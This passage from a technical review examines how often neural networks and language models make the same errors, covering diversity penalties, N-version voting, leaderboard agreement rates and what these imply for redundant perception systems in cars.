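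Pairs of networks with many patterns in common always shared a high proportion of their mistakes. Pairs with few patterns in common varied more, and some still shared a high proportion of their mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found a similar relationship among more than 20 networks with different architectures.

Jiang and colleagues built a simplified model of a yes-or-no task. Some images contain a few common patterns, and others contain a larger number of rare ones. A network answers correctly if it has learned at least one of the patterns in the image, and otherwise it guesses. With their standard settings, the predicted error rate is about 4% on images with common patterns and 42% on images with rare ones. Even if all the guesses were independent, this difference in difficulty would produce an error correlation of 0.23. They also assume that networks with a pattern in common usually guess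 alike, which further increases the overlap in their errors.

The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive but not conclusive. Jiang and colleagues observed which patterns the networks shared but did not change those patterns to see whether the errors changed too. They also defined a pattern as a direction in which the last layer's output varies strongly, which is only one of many possible definitions. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used a different measure of how similarly two networks represent images and found that it had little relation to shared errors.

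A more direct test is to change what a network learns and keep the test images the same. Geirhos and colleagues' two ResNet-50s, one trained on repainted pictures, shared far fewer errors on edge drawings than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both trained on ordinary pictures. Missing information and wrong labels would have affected both pairs, so they can't explain the gap. Differences in accuracy may explain part of it, but the gap suggests that the patterns networks learn strongly affect which errors they share.

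They may also influence which kinds of mistakes networks make. Peychev, Müller and colleagues sorted the errors of more than 900 models by type in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024). A model's accuracy largely predicted what proportion of its errors fell into each type, regardless of its architecture, size or training data. However, models with the same mix of error types can still fail on different images.

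### Correlation among equally uncertain predictions

If difficulty explains the correlation, the correlation should disappear among equally difficult inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this in their small networks for handwritten letters (EMNIST) and CIFAR-10, using the networks' uncertainty as a stand-in for difficulty. A classifier gives each label a probability q, and the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ q log q, measures how spread out they are. It is zero if one label gets all the probability and highest if all labels get the same amount.

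For each image, they added the two networks' entropies. They then sorted the images from most to least certain into eight bins of equal size and calculated ρ within each bin. "Similar" pairs had the same training data, architecture and initialiser, and "different" pairs differed in all three.

| Bin | EMNIST, similar | EMNIST, different | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
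| 1 (most certain) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 8 (least certain) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The correlation persisted in every bin. It was weakest where the networks were least certain, but even there, chi-squared tests rejected independence.

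The correlations near 1 are probably based on few errors. Gottschalk and colleagues do not report how many errors fall in each bin, but their other figures allow a rough estimate for the similar EMNIST pairs. The test set contains 65,600 letters, or 8,200 per bin. Each network misclassifies about 5,800 letters, including about 1,500 that the other gets right. Bins with a correlation near 1 contain almost no unshared errors, so nearly all 1,500 must come from the least certain bins.

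The published correlations are consistent with an error rate of roughly 45% in bin 8, 20% in bin 7, 5% in bin 6 and close to zero in bins 1 to 5. Other combinations are possible, but bins 1 to 5 probably contain no more than about 15% of the errors. If each network makes only ten errors in a bin, sharing nine of them instead of all ten would lower ρ from 1 to 0.9.

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains how ρ can be so high in an easy bin. If nearly every image has a difficulty of 0 and a few have a difficulty of 1, two networks fail on exactly the same images. Mislabeled letters, or letters that look just like a different letter, would have this effect because the networks would be confident about them and wrong every time.

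The test doesn't show that something other than difficulty links the networks, because images in the same bin can still differ in difficulty. Entropy measures how uncertain the two networks are, not how often other networks would fail. For difficulty alone to explain bin 8's correlation of 0.45 at an error rate of 45%, it would need a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points, which is plausible because a network can be unsure and still be right. Sorting the images by the tested networks' own entropies may also affect the correlation, just as removing trivial and impossible images did. A cleaner test would estimate each image's difficulty from a large group of other networks.

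The distinction between uncertainty and difficulty matters for systems that use a second network only when the first is unsure. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes such an ensemble for detecting malicious network traffic. The ensemble treats a classifier's score as a sign of difficulty and passes uncertain cases to the next model. It did considerably better than a single model. But a confident error never reaches the second model, and if Gottschalk and colleagues' results are typical, that model would usually have made the same error.

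## Can networks be trained to fail independently?

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that nobody adjusts one network in response to another's errors. If two networks train together, the second can learn to be right where the first is wrong, so the pair could in principle fail together less often than the product rule predicts. Gottschalk and colleagues tried this after new data and new architectures had failed to make their networks' errors independent. They reduced the correlation, but large reductions made the networks much less accurate.

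### A penalty for shared mistakes

A classifier usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability it gives to the correct label, averaged over the training images. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks, A and B, at the same time and added a penalty J, multiplied by a weight λ:

total loss = cross-entropy of A + cross-entropy of B + λJ

J is the average over the training images of

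−[A is wrong] × log(1 − B's probability for A's answer) − [B is wrong] × log(1 − A's probability for B's answer)

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose A labels a truck "bus". The first bracket is then 1, and the first term depends on how much probability B gives to "bus". The term is 0.05 if that probability is 5%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 90%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%. Training therefore pushes B away from A's mistake. The second term pushes A away from B's mistakes in the same way. When both networks are right, both brackets are 0, so agreeing on the correct label adds no penalty.

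The penalty targets matching wrong answers rather than joint failures. If A labels the truck "bus", B labels it "tree" and neither gives any probability to the other's answer, J is zero although both are wrong. The penalty also applies only to mistakes on the training images. A large network that has learned those images almost perfectly makes hardly any mistakes on them, so the penalty would have little effect.

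When Gottschalk and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 200 on the handwritten letters of EMNIST, the correlation fell from about 0.7 to below 0.3, but average accuracy also fell, from 91% to about 72%. A chi-squared test still rejected independence. The less correlated pair would also be less safe, because two networks with 72% accuracy and a ρ of 0.3 would fail together on about 14% of the letters, compared with 6.5% for a pair trained at λ = 0.

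A mild penalty worked better. Joint accuracy peaked at a λ of 7.5, where ρ was about 0.5, and was almost 1 percentage point above the 93.5% of an ordinary pair. Gottschalk and colleagues describe joint accuracy both as the share of images that at least one network gets right and as the accuracy of the answer they get by adding the two networks' probabilities. The numbers fit the first description, since an ordinary pair with 91.2% accuracy and a ρ of 0.71 has at least one correct answer on 93.5% of the images. On that reading, the penalty cut joint failures from 6.5% to a little over 5.5%. Independent networks with 91% accuracy would fail together on 0.8% of the images.

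The effect also depended on how certain the networks' predictions were. In the eighth of the EMNIST letters with the least certain predictions, the mild penalty reduced ρ from 0.44 to 0.07. In the four most certain eighths, ρ stayed at 0.96 or higher, though these probably contain few errors. On CIFAR-10, the penalty only reduced ρ from 0.33 to 0.21 in the least certain eighth.

Another penalty, applied directly to the correlation, made the correlation negative but improved the combined system less than J did. Some other penalties made training uncontrollable. Networks can therefore be trained to make uncorrelated errors, at least on small images, but in these experiments they also made more errors.

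### Five networks instead of two

Gottschalk and colleagues then trained five networks with a penalty for every pair. They measured how often at least k of the five were right, for each k from 1 to 5. The table compares networks trained separately, networks trained with each of two penalty strengths, and hypothetical independent networks that are each right 91% of the time.

| Networks that must be right | Trained separately (mean ρ 0.67) | λ = 10 (mean ρ 0.53) | λ = 100 (mean ρ 0.43) | Independent |
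|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 96% | 97% | 93% | 99.999% |
| At least 2 | 94% | 93% | 78% | 99.97% |
| At least 3 | 92% | 90% | 64% | 99.4% |
| At least 4 | 90% | 85% | 49% | 93% |
| All 5 | 85% | 76% | 30% | 62% |

The last column follows from the binomial formula. Gottschalk and colleagues give lower predictions for the last two rows, 72% and 32%, but these roughly fit networks with 80% accuracy, not the 92.45% they state.

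If one correct network is enough, the separately trained group fails on 4% of the letters, while independent networks would fail on about 6 in a million. If three networks must be correct, the group succeeds on 92% of the letters, hardly better than a single network. Correlation helps here only when all five networks must be correct, because shared errors leave more letters that every network gets right.

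The milder penalty gains one percentage point in the first row and loses two in the third. Only the first row improves, and its rule is the least practical. It accepts a detection from any one of five networks, so a pedestrian detector using it would also raise the most false alarms, as Gottschalk and colleagues point out.

At a λ of 100, one network kept its accuracy of 91% while another dropped to 39%. With accuracies that far apart, ρ cannot exceed 0.25, even if the weak network fails on every letter that the strong one does. Unequal accuracy therefore explains part of the fall in the mean correlation. The weaker networks still often failed on the same letters.

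### Why forced disagreement costs accuracy

Penalties of this kind go back to the 1990s, when researchers developed negative correlation learning for networks that predict numbers. This method adds a term to each network's loss that rewards errors unlike those of the other networks. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) explains why this seems promising and how it goes wrong.

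Suppose that a car is 50 metres away and two networks estimate 46 and 56 metres. Their average, 51, has a squared error of 1, while the networks' own squared errors average 26. The difference of 25 is exactly the spread of the estimates around their average, since each is 5 metres from it. For the same individual errors, more spread means a better average. Jeffares and colleagues therefore studied the loss

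average individual error − β × spread

Each network trains on its own at β = 0, while at β = 1 the loss depends only on the error of the networks' average. The loss at β = 1 is therefore the same for estimates of 36 and 66 metres as for 46 and 56, because both pairs average 51, even though each estimate in the first pair is off by at least 14 metres. Jeffares and colleagues use the term "learner collusion" for networks shifting their outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. If β is greater than 1, the loss can fall without limit as the shifts grow.

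These shifts appeared in practice. On four datasets of numerical predictions, the spread grew sharply as β approached 1, and subtracting each network's constant offset typically removed about half of it. Leaving out some of the networks also greatly increased the error. This is a serious defect in a redundant system, which should keep working when a channel drops out.

Joint training also gave lower accuracy than separate training for all eight architectures tested on ImageNet, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Five ResNet-18s reached 68.1% when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly. The loss in accuracy appeared mostly near β = 1, so a weaker form of joint training might still be useful.

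The penalty J rewards only distance from another network's wrong answer, not arbitrary spread. But a network might easily reduce J by giving "bus" less probability on every image, including pictures of real buses. That could explain the loss of accuracy under strong penalties, though Gottschalk and colleagues did not test it.

If four classifiers all give the correct label a probability of 99%, they can differ more only if at least one becomes less sure of that label. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is why diversity penalties harm large networks, which are confident and right on most images. Small networks are more often unsure or wrong, and disagreement can be useful in those cases.

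In one study, researchers trained 574 ensembles with four kinds of penalty, set at various strengths to either encourage or discourage diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. The accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18s on ImageNet fell from 71.5% to 70.2% when diversity was encouraged most strongly. Discouraging diversity left 74% of the large-network ensembles at least as good as before.

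Abe and colleagues also found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images that the networks disagreed about more after training with a penalty. This is hard to avoid, since using a penalty to change only the wrong predictions would require knowing in advance which test images the networks will get wrong.

Gottschalk and colleagues used networks with only two or three convolutional layers, so their small gain from a mild penalty fits the pattern for small networks and may not carry over to the much larger ones in a car. However, neither Abe and colleagues nor Jeffares and colleagues focused on joint failures. A system that needs only one correct network could gain even if the averaged answer gets worse, as the first row of the table above shows for λ = 10.

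Recent work has not settled the question. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, applied three versions of negative correlation learning to ensembles of language models and found no significant difference from ordinary ensembles on unfamiliar text. *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles* (2026) favours a penalty, applied to the networks' internal features instead of their answers. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the benefit of such techniques for large models as debated.

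### Choosing dissimilar networks from a pool

A developer can avoid the drawbacks of a penalty by training many networks normally and then picking those whose errors overlap least. Abe and colleagues examined this approach with 304 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which they combined into more than 1,000 groups of four. Some groups mixed architectures, and others contained four separately trained copies of one architecture.

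Among groups whose members were about equally good, the mixed ones did slightly better, so dissimilarity is useful when it doesn't require weaker members. But choosing the most dissimilar networks meant including weaker ones, and the best groups overall consisted of the strongest networks, even though these made nearly identical predictions.

Networks with less correlated errors can also fail together more often, if each network is less accurate. Two networks that are each wrong on 20% of images, with a ρ of 0.4, are both wrong on 10.4%. Two that are each wrong on 10%, with a ρ of 0.8, are both wrong on 8.2%.

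Choosing the pair of networks with the least overlap in errors also makes that overlap look smaller than it is. A pool of 304 networks for one task would contain 46,056 pairs, and some of them will share few errors on a particular test set by luck. The chosen pair needs a second test on images that weren't used to choose it.

### N-version machine learning

Other researchers have applied N-version programming to classifiers by building several versions and letting them vote. In *NV-DNN*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2019) hypothesized that independently trained networks are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. They varied the training process, the network and the training data on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Independent training data reduced shared errors the most, which agrees with the lower correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues found between models trained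 on separate halves of a dataset.

Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* measures shared errors with two numbers, coverage and certainty. Coverage is the share of test images that at least one version gets right, so 1 minus the coverage is the joint failure rate. Certainty is the share that every version gets right. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes similar measures for object detectors.

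Machida trained a convolutional network on MNIST and compared it with a random forest (a vote of many decision trees), a support vector machine and two other neural networks. The convolutional network got 109 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. Machida also ran it on altered copies of those digits. The table, calculated from the published coverages and error counts, shows what each alternative would add as a second version.

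| Second version | Its errors | Shared errors | Shared errors if independent | First network's errors it gets right | First network's right answers it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 293 | 82 | 3 | 27 | 211 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 | 3 | 36 | 223 |
| Network without convolutions | 155 | 56 | 2 | 53 | 99 |
| Larger convolutional network | 89 | 46 | 1 | 63 | 43 |
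| Same network, digit shifted | 393 | 70 | 4 | 39 | 323 |
| Same network, digit rotated | 691 | 76 | 8 | 33 | 615 |
| Same network, noise added | 128 | 93 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

A larger convolutional network is the partner most like the original network, and it is the most useful because it makes the fewest errors. A completely different algorithm shares more errors with the original network than the larger one does, and adds many of its own. Machida did not include a retrained copy of the original network, so we can't tell how much of the larger network's benefit comes from its architecture.

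Voting gained nothing in these tests. With the convolutional network, the random forest and the support vector machine, at least two versions were wrong on 193 digits. The convolutional network alone was wrong on 109, and the product rule predicts only 15 failures for the vote. Machida shows that a vote of three beats the best version only if

errors of the best version alone > errors that only the other two share

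The vote corrects 20 of the convolutional network's errors but overrules it on 104 digits that it had right. With the three neural networks, the vote corrects 26 of the best network's errors and overrules it on 27 digits that it had right, so the vote fails on 90 digits and the best network on 89.

Proenza, González and Arguimbau (2019), in *First exploration of the potential of diverse training and voting*, avoided the problem of weak partners by training the same small network several times on MNIST. Single networks classified 99.26% of the digits correctly on average, compared with 99.34% for majority votes of three networks and 99.36% for sums of the three networks' probabilities. Combining networks therefore gained at most 10 digits in 10,000, and the best single network (99.39%) was more accurate than the worst vote (99.27%).

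They also gave each network its own random share of the training images. Five networks, each trained on a fifth of the images, reached 98.8% accuracy when their probabilities were added together. A single network trained on all the images averaged 99.2%, so splitting the data lowered accuracy more than combining the networks raised it.

Later work from Tsukuba used more realistic images and better ways of combining the networks' answers. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on the same German traffic signs and tested them on 6,315 images.

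| System | Accuracy | Errors | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0, the best single network | 98.13% | 118 | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 134 | 17 |
| Sum of probabilities | 98.32% | 106 | 14 |
| Weighted sum of probabilities | 98.40% | 101 | 11 |

Dangerous errors are those that could lead to a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. Gao and colleagues' weighted sum gave more weight to networks that had made fewer dangerous errors on a separate set of images. The majority vote did worse than the best network, perhaps partly because the system used the answer of AlexNet, the weakest network, whenever all three disagreed. If the errors had been independent, at least two networks would have been wrong on only about 19 images.

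The weighted sum did better than EfficientNetB0 by only 17 images, and a difference of six dangerous errors could easily be chance. EfficientNetB0 also received 57% of the weight, so the combined answer depends mostly on that network.

### Changing the input

A system can also run one network twice on slightly different images, which takes less work than building a second network. Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* models when this should help. Suppose two networks each fail on 20% of images and share half of their errors, and a network that fails on one image of a scene has a 40% chance of failing on another image of it. Both outputs are then wrong 10% of the time with two networks and one image, 8% with one network and two images, and 6% with two networks that each get a different image. If failures were independent, both would be wrong 4% of the time.

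These are assumed values, and the MNIST results are less encouraging. When the digit is shifted by two pixels, the same network corrects 39 of its 109 errors, more than the random forest corrects. But the shift also causes the network to misclassify 323 digits it had classified correctly. A system that stopped whenever exactly one of the two answers was wrong would stop 362 times to catch 39 errors.

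*N-version Machine Learning System*, an overview by the Tsukuba group's Laboratory for System Dependability, reports a more favourable case. When a network classified 980 images of the digit 0 and altered copies of them, it made only one error common to both. But it made only three errors on the original images, so there was little to improve.

On Belgian traffic signs, the network missed three of 45 stop signs, and it missed the same three after Machida shifted, rotated or added noise to the images. It read only 13 of the 45 correctly in all four versions. Altering an image adds no information about the scene, but a second viewpoint can. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave five networks different views of three-dimensional digits, the mean error correlation was only about 0.25 without any penalty.

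## Do more accurate models share more of their errors?

In the largest comparisons so far, two language models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were accurate overall. If perception networks behave the same way, a second channel will correct a smaller share of the first channel's errors as both improve. But the overlap may grow because the remaining errors are the hardest to avoid, even if the models aren't becoming more alike.

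### Strong and weak image classifiers

Mania and Sra use the term "dominance probability" for the share of images that the weaker of two models gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. If it is zero, the weaker model can't correct any of the stronger model's errors. Among their 66 ImageNet models, it was always below 9% and usually below 5%.

The dominance probability, the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger model gets wrong, suggests shared errors when it is lower than independent errors would produce, as the actual values are. A low value alone is not always a sign of shared errors, because the probability can never exceed the stronger model's error rate. It also falls as the accuracy gap widens, even if errors are independent. If the stronger model is right on 80% of the images, the expected value drops from 14% for an independent partner with 70% accuracy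 to 8% for one with 40%. At a dominance probability of 5%, a model with 70% accuracy is right on only a quarter of the images that a model with 80% accuracy gets wrong. Their ρ is then 0.49, and the highest value possible at those accuracies is 0.76.

Mania and Sra used these low values to explain why models' accuracies on the original ImageNet test pictures almost linearly predict their accuracies on a new set collected by other researchers, even though accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set. They proved that the relationship must be nearly linear if stronger models dominate weaker ones and the new pictures are not too different. For three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, independent errors could leave the middle model 16 points off the line through the other two, while perfect dominance limits the distance to 5.5 points.

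CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, was the only model at the time to do clearly better on the new pictures than the line predicted. Mania and Sra guessed that its errors were unlike those of earlier models, but did not test this. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured accuracies and error inconsistencies that can be used to check the guess. Zero-shot CLIP-L, paired with a ResNet-50 of about the same accuracy, has a dominance probability of 10.7%, nearly as high as ALIGN's 11% and above that of any pair among the 66 models. For CLIP-S with a final layer fitted to the ImageNet labels, the probability is only 8%, within the range for the older models.

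These results don't show that overlap grows with accuracy. κ was about 0.6 both for the 66 ImageNet models, which averaged 76% accuracy, and for the CIFAR-10 networks with 97% accuracy, although the two test sets are hard to compare. On the farmland image, however, the four strongest classifiers shared more errors than the average pair. The evidence for a trend comes mainly from language models.

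### Language models on public leaderboards

Models on a leaderboard all answer the same questions, so any two can be compared on the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues used two leaderboards to measure the agreement rate, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had chosen wrong answers at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, and the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

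One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A match this close suggests a common origin, so buying from two suppliers does not guarantee two different models.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the agreement rate depends on the models' properties. The table shows the predicted change, in percentage points, relative to two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures. "Strong" and "weak" models are one standard deviation above and below average accuracy.

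| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both strong | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| One strong, one weak | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| Both weak | −0.4 | −8.3 |

On HELM, accuracy affects agreement far more than the company does. The Hugging Face results are less clear, because two weak models agree almost as often as two average ones. Kim and colleagues also repeated the analysis on all questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. On Hugging Face, agreement was then higher if both models were strong or both were weak, and accuracy had no other effect. Much of the apparent effect of accuracy on that leaderboard may therefore come from the two models being similarly accurate.

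In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models whose ratings correlated best with human ratings again had the most strongly correlated errors, while whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

The regressions explain between 34% and 61% of the variation between pairs. They probably make the estimates look more precise than they are, because they treat each pair as an independent observation even though every Hugging Face model appears in 348 pairs.

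### Similarity and capability

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, a similarity measure that compares the probabilities models give to each answer. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers, so that a developer's related models couldn't produce the trend. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most of the reasoning tasks.

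More capable models are often more confident, and confidence alone can raise CAPA, which is low even for identical models if they are unsure of their answers. Confidence can't explain the whole trend, though, because error consistency, which doesn't use the models' probabilities, also rose with accuracy.

Guessing may explain another part of the trend. The pool included very small models, such as one with 160 million parameters, which probably guessed on many ten-option questions. Random guesses produce errors that overlap no more than chance predicts. As models stop guessing, their remaining errors become more systematic and can coincide more often than that. A road-scene detector that already works well is past that stage, so this part of the trend is weak evidence about its errors.

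The trend was steeper among models with instruction tuning, which is extra training on examples of requests and good responses. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because developers use similar examples. They also compared transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with Falcon Mamba, which has a different design, and concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. That conclusion is uncertain, because the instruction-tuned Falcon transformer had a CAPA of 0.16 to 0.17 with similar models from Meta and Mistral, while Falcon Mamba had only about 0.06 with the same models. However, this large difference comes from a single Mamba model.

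Shared errors cause practical problems when one language model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of up to 39 others without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. The largest Qwen2.5 model accepted 71% of the answers from a small model of the same family and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues explain that this happens because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

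### Does mixing model families help?

Even if accurate models tend to share errors, a developer might reduce the overlap by choosing models from different families. Among the 17 vision-language models in *Hidden Clones*, errors were more strongly correlated within families (0.67) than across them (0.53).

Taking model families into account brought small gains in accuracy at best. One method in *Hidden Clones* gave each family a single vote instead of one per model. This raised accuracy from zero to 26% on the 2.5% of questions where the best model was right but the majority was wrong. But it lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on the 48% of questions where the best model and the majority were both right. Over all questions, the losses slightly outweighed the gains. A version that gave stronger families more weight raised accuracy by 0.5 points.

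Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than between them. They asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that are hard to know exactly, and measured each error in powers of ten, with a sign for too high or too low. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 models equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Errors in repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which makes 30 answers equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones.

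The two studies may disagree for several reasons.

- **Near-copies.** Fine-tuned or differently prompted copies of the same model raise the average within families in *Hidden Clones*.
- **Unequal accuracy.** Two of the 17 models were right on only about 60% of the questions in the main test, while the best was right on 86%. A 60% model and an 86% model cannot have an error correlation above about 0.5. Pairs that combine one of these weak models with a stronger one make up 29 of the 121 pairs across families but only one of the 15 within them, which lowers the average across families.
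- **Different kinds of error.** All 15 models in the estimation study overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. When unrelated models already share so much of their error, family resemblance is harder to see.
- **Few pairs.** Fifteen models form only 105 pairs, few of them related. A family effect as small as the 2.2 percentage points on HELM would be easy to miss.

A small family effect would be consistent with both studies. Avoiding near-copies is clearly worthwhile, but models from different families still share many errors.

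*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda et al., 2025) tested one model from each of five companies on 500 everyday calculations. The models were right on 45% to 63% of the tasks, and their error correlations ranged from about 0.40 to 0.65. Five models with correlations in that range are equivalent to between 1.4 and 1.9 models with independent errors. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors, and an answer counted as wrong unless it matched the reference to the last displayed digit, so strict marking may explain part of the overlap.

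Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that forecast the outcome of 568 yes-or-no questions. But this number is not comparable with the others. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Every forecast is therefore too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't, so the errors move together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose that half the events happen and two programs output random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts one of 0.083, so the correlation between the errors is

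0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

Spiro's result is barely higher, so it is weak evidence that the three models reason alike.

### Harder questions or more similar models?

The overlap in errors can grow with accuracy even if the models err independently on each input. In the worked example on input difficulty, networks always missed 11.5% of the images, never missed 46% and missed each of the others with probability 0.4. Suppose that better training lowers that probability to 0.1 but leaves the always-missed images unchanged. The table compares this with training that instead makes half of the always-missed images easy.

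| | Original networks | Better on the middle group | Half of the always-missed images become easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.5% | 15.8% | 22.8% |
| Joint failures | 18.3% | 11.9% | 12.6% |
| Joint failures if independent | 8.1% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Both kinds of training make joint failures rarer, but one raises ρ and the other lowers it. Correlation can rise because developers have fixed the errors that only some networks made, while the errors common to all remain. The pair in the middle column is safer than the original pair, even though its second network corrects a smaller share of the first one's errors.

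Wrong answer keys can produce the same pattern in the agreement rate. Suppose that 2% of the questions have a wrong key, and that two models always give the true answer to these questions, so both are marked wrong. On the other questions that they both miss, their answers match 40% of the time. If those other questions make up 30% of the test, the agreement rate is 44%. If the models improve and the share falls to 5%, the agreement rate rises to 57%, although their real errors match no more often than before. However, wrong keys were not the main cause in the estimation study. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing them changed the models' average error by only 5.3%.

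Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty explains their trend. They grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found that average similarity was nearly the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. But they averaged over strong and weak models within each group. A more direct test would check whether strong models are still more similar to each other than weak models are on equally difficult questions.

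Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, which predicts how likely each answer is to be right from estimates of the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. They then measured the correlation between language models that these predictions left unexplained. This correlation was at least as high as in the earlier studies when they ignored difficulty, but much lower when they included it. For some pairs of models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

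This is inconclusive because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the unexplained correlation almost vanished, since any question that all of these models missed counted as hard. When they added models from other companies, some of which answered those questions correctly, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The same happened with 40 random forests that predicted people's incomes. Jo and colleagues could not tell from these two experiments whether the HELM models make independent errors on questions of equal difficulty, or are so alike that the method counts their shared weaknesses as difficulty.

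They also proved that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can account for any correlation. Three models, for example, can produce only eight patterns of right and wrong answers. If the questions behind each pattern are treated as a separate type, each model is either always right or always wrong on that type, so no correlation remains within it. A claim that models are independent "apart from difficulty" is therefore empty unless it specifies how difficulty is measured and on which models.

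The increase in shared errors among more accurate language models is well documented, but its cause is still unsettled. The cause affects the remedy for a redundant system. Adding a model with different training might help if the existing models fail together because they learned the same things, but it won't help if the input lacks the necessary information or the answer key is wrong.

### From question answering to perception

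The arithmetic in these examples applies to any classifier or detector, so an update to a perception system can raise ρ and still make joint failures rarer.

The importance of individual accuracy probably carries over as well. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of their models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, a mixture's error had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error, but only −0.10 with how strongly the members' errors were correlated. Abe and colleagues similarly found that the best groups of image classifiers consisted of the strongest networks. Both results, however, concern the models' combined answers rather than their joint failures.

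The correlations themselves do not carry over from language models to the detectors in cars. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, whereas a carmaker may train its detectors on its own recordings. A multiple-choice question also offers only a few wrong answers, so every model may pick the same one, while a detector that misses a pedestrian is not choosing from a list. And language models all receive the same words as input, but a camera and a lidar measure different things.

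Vision-language models come closest to perception because they have to interpret pictures, but the questions in *Hidden Clones* also test reading, counting and reasoning. The best model missed about 14% of the questions in the main test, which is far above the error rates a car needs, and no study described here measures the overlap at such low rates. A developer would have to measure the overlap again for each new version, by counting how many of one channel's missed objects the other channel also misses.

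## Do networks also fail together on unusual images?

Most of the studies so far tested networks on pictures much like those they were trained on. A carmaker can find and fix the errors these tests reveal, so the remaining accidents are more likely to involve scenes that are rare in the test set. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) notes that ImageNet's test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups, whereas images in real use also include bad weather, obscured objects and objects outside the network's classes.

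Two networks can fail together far more often on the road than in a test on ordinary images. Suppose that 1 object in 1,000 appears in an unusual scene, that each network misses half of those objects but only 1 in 1,000 of the rest, and that their failures are independent within each kind of scene. In a test on ordinary scenes alone, both networks would miss one object in a million. On the road, both would miss about 251 in a million, nearly all in unusual scenes, although each network misses only 0.15% of objects overall. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of varying difficulty, but here the test set leaves out the difficult inputs.

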